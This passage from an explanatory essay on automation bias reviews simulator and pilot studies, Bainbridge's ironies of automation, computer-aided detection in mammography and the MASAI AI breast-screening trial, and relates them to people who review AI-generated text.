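The first row shows omission errors and the second commission errors. Only the first allows a direct comparison, since nobody can follow a wrong instruction they never received. (Pressing any button counted as noticing an unannounced event, which flatters both groups a little.)

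Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. The published abstract says that students without the aid "out-performed" those with it, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of the full set.

The students look much worse as overseers. Someone who only followed the aid's instructions would have responded correctly to 88 events, and the students with the aid averaged 88.67. They caught 47% of the aid's failures but also responded incorrectly to about five events that it got right, so their oversight added less than one correct response per hundred events. By Schlicker and colleagues' two criteria, they did clearly better than people alone but hardly better than the aid alone.

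### Pilots, crews, training and accountability

Professional pilots are also susceptible to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with computerized displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been there.

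Unlike that test, another simulator study had a comparison group. According to Aviation Today, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews who used a paper checklist.

Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error in a study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the same simulator and an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The copilots were busy with multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties, so a second person with nothing else to do might still help. The arrangement also differs from the AI Act's rule for biometric identification, under which two people must confirm a match separately.

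The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, another that they must check them, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
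| "You can verify" | 3.84 (64%) |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 (55%) |
| Explanation of automation bias, plus "you must verify" | 2.59 (43%) |

Of the three interventions, only the explanation reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions) by a statistically significant amount. Neither it, the order to verify, nor the on-screen reminder reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of 6 across all groups. The AI Act's drafters therefore have some evidence that awareness helps, but only against commission errors, and even the best-trained group followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report how often that group ignored correct instructions, so the training may have made people more suspicious of all instructions.

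Accountability had a broader effect, at least on students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Those accountable for their response times or tracking did no better than students accountable for nothing. A hospital that tells its doctors it will monitor how quickly they clear their inboxes is holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

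Mosier and colleagues found that when experimenters imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

### Why people stop looking

People might follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never look at the gauges, or because they look and believe the computer anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The distinction matters for design because making a gauge more visible can only help people who would believe it over the computer.

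Skitka tried to determine whether people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges or had discounted what the gauges showed. Between 61 and 70 students read each of three written scenarios, about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each scenario a computer and the gauges disagreed, and students read how reliable each source was before choosing which to follow. They showed no overall preference for the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they generally followed the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges rather than discounted them.

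I would be wary of carrying this over completely.

Students answering a questionnaire don't have to operate a joystick or work under time pressure. The accountability study also attributed commission errors partly to a belief that the aid's judgment was superior. In the car and power plant scenarios, students showed a different bias. They tended to follow whichever source recommended action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. Automated aids usually recommend action, so some commission errors may come from a preference for acting.

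Divided attention explains much of the failure to look. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, covers automation bias and complacency, which means insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, as the joystick task did in the simulator. The review finds both problems in novices and experts, and concludes that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training did reduce commission errors in the crew experiment, which fits the review's conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate.

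Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how experience makes the problem worse. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, they have less reason to check the next time. A failure can restore their caution, but only if they notice it.

Students in the simulator thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who thought the aid was less accurate made fewer errors themselves, but they may have thought so because they had caught more of its mistakes.

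The strongest correlation was with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when someone or something else shares the job. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (r = 0.44). Because they answered after the session, some may have been describing what they had done rather than an attitude they already held.

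### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty years before these experiments, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She points out that companies install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly. She calls this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that.

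Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Having them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who used to run the process by hand and now only monitors it will also be out of practice when it fails, which is when they need the most skill.

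Some of her remedies apply directly to AI. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. *Ironies of Automation* (Strauch, 2017), a review by a retired US accident investigator, found that the issues she raised were still unresolved.

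### When not checking is rational

Calling all of this a bias may be unfair to the people involved. If an aid is nearly always right and checking takes effort, a sensible person will sometimes skip the check and occasionally get caught out. Whether that is a mistake depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, h the probability that a check catches the error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Ignoring false alarms, checking is worthwhile when

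p × h × L > c

Suppose 2% of an AI's drafts are wrong, and a check takes three minutes and catches 70% of the errors. Checking is worthwhile only if an error does harm equivalent to losing more than 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about 214 minutes, of someone's time. It is rational to skip the check when the error would be a clumsy sentence in an internal memo, but clearly irrational when it would be a missed emergency in a patient's message. If the model improves until only one draft in 1,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to about 71 hours. If a better screen cuts the check to 20 seconds at the original error rate, the threshold falls to 24 minutes, so designers can change when checking is rational.

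In the simulator, 6 of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, and the students could have caught all six by checking the gauges. Checking was worthwhile if a wrong response was at least 16 times as bad for a student as the effort of checking. The students received course credit for taking part, so errors may not have mattered that much to them. The accountability result fits this explanation, because errors matter more to people who are answerable for accuracy.

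The argument explains other results less well. The students believed that about 18% of instructions were wrong, and at that rate checking was worthwhile at about a third of those stakes. The pilots had a great deal to lose by shutting down a healthy engine, yet they did it, against their own stated rule. They may have felt that ignoring a real fire would be worse, but that is a reason to check the other indicators quickly rather than skip them.

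Skipping a check can be bad for everyone else even when it is rational for the reviewer. A doctor who checks a draft spends their own time, but the patient bears most of the loss if the draft is wrong. An organization whose reviewers rationally skip most checks cannot count those reviewers as a safeguard.

### From gauges to generated text

People who check a language model's output are in a similar position to the students with the aid. The system is usually right, they know it can be wrong, they have other work to do, and they see its answer before forming their own. They can make both kinds of error. A doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply with the wrong diagnosis makes a commission error. A doctor who overlooks an allergy because the AI's summary left it out makes an omission error, as does a radiologist who misses a cancer that software failed to mark.

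The biggest difference from reviewing generated text is that the simulator had an independent, fully reliable source of information on the same screen. A glance at a gauge showed clearly whether it was in the red zone. Someone reviewing generated text may have to open a long document, run a test or rely on their own knowledge, and may still be unsure afterwards. Often the easiest evidence to get is an explanation from the same model, which can be wrong in the same way as the answer. The simulator mostly measured whether people looked at the gauges, but catching a language model's errors also depends on whether people can tell what is true.

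The error rates from the simulator don't carry over to language models. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events, far more often than a good cockpit system would, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A person reading a draft usually has more time than that, and some errors in text are obvious.

Skitka suggests making automated aids less psychologically "loud", so that they don't drown out other information, and presenting that information just as prominently. A designer can do this where there is a separate source of information, such as a gauge. For example, an interface can show a patient's allergy list from the medical record beside the AI's summary. A legal argument or a research plan may have no such source, and making the AI's answer less prominent will not show the reviewer whether it is right.

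## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2015

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a person to look at again. In breast screening, that person is called a reader. Readers are radiologists or other trained professionals who examine a woman's breast X-rays, called mammograms, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Readers with CAD were in much the same position as the students in Skitka's simulator, except that a mammogram is far harder to read than a gauge.

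The software can mark healthy tissue or leave a cancer unmarked. To oversee it well, a reader has to dismiss the false marks and find the unmarked cancers.

FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology, in June 1998. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* describes a system in which a laser scanned the film and a computer searched the digital image for suspicious areas. After reading the film in the usual way, the radiologist looked at a video display of the image with those areas marked, then went back to the same places on the film to decide whether they had overlooked anything. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) gives the purpose as "minimizing observational oversights", and the software was not meant to diagnose anything.

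The order of these steps supported an argument that the software was safe. The handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, quotes a warning on the device's label that a missing mark should not dissuade the user from following up a finding. If readers reach their own verdict first and never cancel a recall because a mark is missing, the software can only add recalls, so the catch rate can't fall, however many cancers the software misses. This assumes that readers search the film as carefully as they did before they had the software.

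### Why regulators approved it

According to Oncology NEWS International, studies showed that R2's ImageChecker helped radiologists detect almost 88 of 100 cancers, up from about 80. An FDA advisory panel unanimously endorsed the device. An FDA medical officer estimated that it could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms than readers were identifying, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

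The early evaluations behind the approval measured the software's potential to help readers catch cancers they had missed. Researchers collected mammograms that readers had passed as normal, from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. If experts could see the cancer in hindsight and the software marked it, the software could in principle have helped a reader catch it earlier.

Hindsight makes such counts unreliable. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), a later study of missed cancers, three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that readers had judged normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the cancer diagnosis. They recommended further tests in 313 cases, but the area that worried them matched the later cancer in only 177. No screening program could use a threshold that sends 83% of cases for further tests.

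Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* summarizes the evidence for a rival system. In a study of 327 cancer cases, the software detected lesions worth acting on in 23% of the earlier exams that readers had passed as negative. In a separate test, ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of screening cases with the software's marks and 15.1% without them. The first study measured the benefit by counting what the software marked, while the second measured the increase in recalls by observing how radiologists used the marks. A fair comparison would have measured both effects by observing radiologists.

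### Two thousand marks for five cancers

ImageChecker marked around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it did so by also marking a lot of healthy tissue. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, cite an average of 2.06 marks per case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,060 marks, and typically four or five of the women would be found to have cancer.

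On the most optimistic view of CAD, it helps readers find 20% more cancers. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that this would mean about one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and that the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Readers could easily learn to discount the marks, as the Therac-25's operators had learned to discount its error messages.

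In 2001, US radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

### Seven facilities that adopted CAD

In 2007, US researchers published an analysis of 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in three states, taken between 1998 and 2002. Alberdi and colleagues call it one of the largest studies of CAD up to that time. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker during those years, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

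| Per 1,000 screening mammograms at the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| – invasive cancers | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| – ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

With CAD, the facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and detected 0.05 more cancers per 1,000. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom readers did not recall, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected, which is more favorable to CAD than the raw figures suggest.

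That additional cancer could well be a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and progresses more slowly than invasive cancer. The software was good at marking calcifications, the specks of calcium that often accompany this early form. Neither the rise in in situ cancers nor the fall in invasive ones was statistically significant by itself.

The share of cancers that readers caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0% with CAD, though this could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that readers became more willing to recall women (the criterion c fell from 0.22 to 0.07) but no better at telling who had cancer (d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it).

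A comparison across all 43 facilities gave a worse result for CAD. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients, radiologists and facilities, and calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that radiologists rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The area was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, a drop that a change in the radiologists' threshold for suspicion would not produce by itself.

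This was an observational study, so something else about the adopting facilities may explain part of the difference. Only seven facilities adopted CAD, and they read mammograms from only 156 women with cancer after adopting it. The researchers calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure an effect on the catch rate with high statistical power. They ruled out an initial three-month learning period as the explanation.

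Defenders of CAD have pointed out that comparing catch rates between groups can understate its benefit, because registries record a missed cancer only if it surfaces during follow-up, here one year. Suppose readers find 80 of 100 known cancers, and CAD helps them find eight more that would otherwise have surfaced years later. The readers have found 10% more cancers, but the catch rate rises only from 80% to 81% (88 of 108). But such a benefit should also have noticeably raised the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women, which hardly changed at the seven facilities.

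### When the software missed a cancer

None of these totals shows what readers do when the software fails. A British trial had the right design to test this, because 50 readers judged the same 180 cases twice, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers readers caught or how many false alarms they raised. But the software missed only about 15 of the 60 cancers, too few for the analysis Alberdi and colleagues wanted to do.

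The researchers therefore put together a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of those, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the set with the software's output. They weren't told that the software would be much less reliable than before.

These readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. To test whether the software had misled them or the cases were just hard, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. Those readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

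| Cases in the test set | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

The gap was widest for the cancers without any marks, some of which were probably invisible. Six experienced readers looked at all the cancers again, knowing where they were, and from their answers the researchers concluded that nobody could have detected six of the cancers on the mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

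Part of this gap may come from the readers rather than the software. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign people at random. The group with CAD included more radiologists (12, against 6), which should have helped it if anything. Yet even when the software had marked a cancer correctly, readers with CAD recalled 81% of cases, against 90% for readers without it. That difference isn't statistically significant, but correct marks should have led readers to recall more cancers, so the group with CAD may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance accounts for all nine points, the software could account for about 12 of the 21 points on visible, unmarked cancers.

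Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, got around this problem by returning to the original trial, where every reader had judged every case both ways. They went through 2,889 paper reports to see which spots each reader had noted. The 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had missed contained 82 separate signs of cancer. The software had correctly marked 48 of these and failed on 34. When readers used it, they were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge the marked signs suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to judge the others suspicious. The average effect was therefore

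(48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7) ÷ 82 ≈ −0.4 points

CAD helped readers with some cancers and hindered them with others, so anyone who measured only the average effect would conclude that it does nothing or that readers ignore it.

This is better evidence than the comparison of two groups, and it suggests a much smaller effect. The special test set probably exaggerates the harm. However, the two figures measure somewhat different things, since one counts recalled women and the other counts individual spots on the image. In another experiment, summarized in the handbook chapter, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they too caught more of the visible cancers that the software marked and fewer of those it didn't.

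Given the two effects measured in the trial, the average effect becomes positive once the software correctly marks more than about 65% of such signs. A developer can pass that threshold by improving the software, without making readers any better at catching the cancers it still misses. Readers may get worse at catching those cancers if they come to rely more on the improved software.

The paper reports also show that a reader can correctly recall a woman who has cancer without having spotted the cancer. In about 13.5% of the recalls in these cancer cases, the reader had marked something else. This happened 196 times with the software and 196 times without it. The woman might still be diagnosed, or the follow-up tests might examine the wrong spot. A test of people who review AI-written text would have the same problem if it counted every rejection of a faulty draft as catching the error,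 because some reviewers will have objected to a sentence that was fine.

### Why readers miss unmarked cancers

One possible mechanism is that a reader who expects the software to mark anything important stops looking sooner, as the students did with the gauges. The other is that a reader notices something ambiguous, sees that the software hasn't marked it, and takes this as a sign that it is harmless. The reader is then using a detection aid for diagnosis, despite the warning on the label.

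Researchers who watched readers at work saw marks influence decisions about whether to recall women. One reader recalled a woman because of a mark on an ambiguous case, saying "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others treated a missing mark as evidence against a recall.

The numbers from the special test set fit this second mechanism fairly well. On images with no marks, readers with CAD recalled fewer women with cancer, but also half as many healthy women (6% against 12%). Excluding the invisible cancers, the threshold (c) was about 0.54 without the software and 1.00 with it, while discrimination (d′) was 1.28 and 1.12, so most of the difference was in the threshold. A shortened search could produce similar numbers, however, because a reader who looks at fewer spots finds fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms.

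It is reasonable for a reader to be reassured when the software marks nothing. Because it marks most women, the absence of marks is more informative than their presence. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and that the software correctly marks 90% of cancers and leaves a quarter of healthy women without any marks, roughly as in the trial. Among the 750 or so women with marks, about 6 in 1,000 have cancer, which is barely above the overall rate. Among the 250 or so without marks, at most 2 in 1,000 do.

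Readers may also change their threshold for recall without breaking any rule. If they know they will see the software's marks afterwards, they may be quicker to write "no recall" in their first, supposedly independent verdict, because they expect the software to catch any mistake. The catch rate then falls even though they never cancel a recall. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that instructions can prevent this.

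Their chapter suggests three changes. The interface could require readers to mark every feature they consider relevant before it shows the software's marks, although busy readers might find ways around this. It could also leave out marks on features the reader has already noted. Managers could occasionally plant cases with wrong output in the normal workload to remind readers what the software's failures look like. The trial and its follow-up studies tested none of these ideas, but later laboratory experiments compared ways of timing and displaying AI advice.

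Readers may need reminders because they don't seem to notice the software's failures on their own. Ten of the 20 readers in the special test filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the original trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

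### Help for weaker readers, harm for stronger ones

The average also combines different kinds of readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, scored each of the trial's 50 readers by their catch rate minus their false alarm rate when reading without CAD. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without CAD.

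For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six strongest readers, it lowered detection of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had caught about 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers 29%, so a 14.5-point loss would eliminate their lead.

The software was also least useful on the difficult cancers, where readers most needed help. It marked only 4 of those 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. Alberdi and colleagues recommend tuning such tools to find what people tend to miss, even if the tools' overall accuracy doesn't improve. A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is also a problem when one language model checks another.

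The evidence that CAD harmed the strongest readers is weaker than it looks. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at the data, and the finding rests on six people and 15 cancers. Those six had scored best without CAD, so some were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse the next time with or without CAD. The researchers considered this explanation, known as regression toward the mean, and thought it unlikely to matter much.

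The 2008 analysis offers a better safeguard because it scored readers on both sessions together. It still estimated that the top 10–20% of readers did worse on moderately difficult signs of cancer when they saw correct marks. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distracted these readers, or that seeing so many false marks had made them less suspicious of a doubtful spot when it was marked. The harm to skilled readers is plausible, but its size is unknown.

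### The best evidence for CAD, and the largest study against it

The strongest result in CAD's favor comes from a randomized trial at three centers in England, where two people usually read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The trial assigned 31,057 women to one method, the other or, in most cases, both. Of the women whose mammograms were read both ways, 227 had cancer. Two readers detected 199 of these cancers, and one reader with CAD detected 198. Two readers recalled 3.4% of women, and one reader with CAD recalled 3.9%.

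This is a real success for CAD. Two readers generally find more cancers than one, so the software probably helped the single reader. But the trial had no group with one reader and no software, which was the relevant comparison for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads alone. The English readers also had a much higher threshold for recall than the American ones, who recalled 13.2% of women when they used CAD. The English readers must have been dismissing nearly all of the software's marks. Although the totals were nearly equal, each method found some cancers that the other missed, and the published summary doesn't include the single readers' results for cancers that the software left unmarked.

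Lehman and colleagues had far more data on ordinary American practice than the 2007 study. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Digital images had replaced film, and radiologists had had years to get used to the software.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 4.1 | 4.1 |
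| Catch rate of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

CAD improved none of the measures of accuracy, and excluding each radiologist's first year with it made no difference. This study did not find the extra false alarms seen in the earlier one.

The last row is the most worrying, because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software. If the difference is real, and 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, CAD led these radiologists to miss one additional cancer for about every 3,200 women. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, since this was a subgroup analysis. The study did not randomize which mammograms were read with CAD, and radiologists may have used it more for difficult cases. These 107 radiologists also read most of their mammograms with CAD, which left relatively few for comparison. The direction of the difference does agree with the British experiments.

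By then CAD was costing more than $400 million a year in the United States. Fenton, who had led the 2007 study of the 43 facilities, responded to Lehman's results in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* by calling on Congress to end the Medicare payments. Fenton also wanted society not to invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had proved that they work in practice.

The FDA has since changed its requirements for this kind of software, which it moved to a lower risk class in 2020. The current rule, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, requires makers to show that the device improves readers' performance when used as instructed. The label must describe the intended reading procedure and the situations in which the device may fail. Makers must also test enough cases from important subgroups, such as different kinds of lesions. But the rule doesn't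 expressly require them to report how often readers catch cancers that the software misses.

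## Deep-learning AI in breast screening

The CAD software of the 1990s and 2000s gave radiologists little or no benefit in ordinary practice. Newer systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labeled examples what a cancer looks like. The developers of one, Transpara, trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The examples included cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed, which fits Alberdi and colleagues' advice to build such tools around what people overlook.

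The newer systems mark suspicious spots and also give the whole examination a risk score. Transpara's score runs from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. In earlier studies of the same version, 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a score of 10. So did 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after readers have passed a mammogram as normal.

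A clinic can act on such a score before anyone opens the image. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, lists several ways to use AI in this process. It could replace one of the two readers, read low-risk examinations alone, send high-risk ones to a consensus meeting, or automatically recall women whose score is above a threshold. Clinics can also choose when radiologists see the AI's output, for example only at the consensus meeting, to limit automation bias.

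### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used the score to decide how many people read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The 16 radiologists each rolled a die before a session to determine which group's images to read.

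In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). About 70% of examinations had no marks. The top 1% carried a special flag, and readers were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

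*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts of cancers, recalls and readings below are from Hernström and colleagues, and the count of interval cancers is from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
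|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This result is much better than the older software ever achieved in practice. The catch rate rose while the false alarm rate stayed the same, so readers did not just become more willing to recall women. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Radiologists also did 44% less reading. From the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

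The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise this rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded, but the trial was too small to show whether AI lowers it.

The catch rate also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Because the groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size, most of the other 65 would probably have surfaced later or not at all. Finding a cancer years earlier can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis) only does harm. Somewhat reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the other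 group. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

### Using the bias on purpose

MASAI's designers wanted the AI's output to influence how suspicious the reader was, which designers usually try to prevent. Lång and colleagues write that their rationale was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers who knew the AI's score to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

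Their figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show why this could work:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Readers can learn the base rate from the score and adjust their threshold for recall to match. Without the score, they have to use one threshold for everyone. If missing a cancer and recalling a woman unnecessarily were equally bad, the formula for the best threshold would require odds of about 5,000 to 1 from the image itself before recalling a woman with a low score, but only about 13 to 1 at a score of 10. Missing a cancer is much worse, so both thresholds should be far lower in practice, but the ratio between them stays the same.

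A low score could make readers careless about the few cancers that the AI has underrated, and only one person looks at those images. Nobody has yet reported whether readers' thresholds moved as intended. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that her team is running the same software on the control group's images to find out. The team can then compare readers who saw a low score with readers who judged equally low-scoring images without seeing the score.

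Readers did not always follow the AI. They recalled 189 (39%) of the 490 examinations with the special flag, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of the 189 women recalled, 136 had cancer.

### Accuracy, routing and display

MASAI compared two complete procedures. Readers in the AI group had a more accurate aid than the old CAD, but they also knew the risk score, usually worked without a second reader, and saw the marks only after their own reading. Because these differences were tested together, we can't separate their effects. Routing may have contributed most, because it concentrated second readings on the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the detected cancers, but the marks or the visible score may have contributed more.

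Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. A clinic that buys the same software but shows the marks from the start, or routes examinations differently, is using a procedure that MASAI did not test. To separate the effects of these design choices, a trial would need to randomize each one, for example by hiding the score from half the readers in the AI group.

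MASAI meets one of Schlicker and colleagues' criteria for oversight, that people with AI do no worse than people alone. It had no group in which the AI decided by itself, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The limitations the researchers acknowledged include using one AI system and one make of mammography machine, over a single screening round (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Nearly all of the radiologists were experienced.

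### When the AI is wrong

A trial of ordinary screening contains few AI errors, so it shows little about how readers respond to them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with planted errors. Their 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

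| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help readers got from correct ones.

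These results are compatible with MASAI's. A reader's overall accuracy is an average of the two columns, weighted by how often the AI is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, the inexperienced readers' accuracy is

(1 − e) × 79.7% + e × 19.8%

At these rates, average accuracy is 62% when 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, 77% when 5% are wrong, and 79% when 1% are wrong. So a very accurate AI can raise average performance even if its users correct only one in five of its errors. MASAI measured average performance, while Dratsch and colleagues measured performance when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight is supposed to help.

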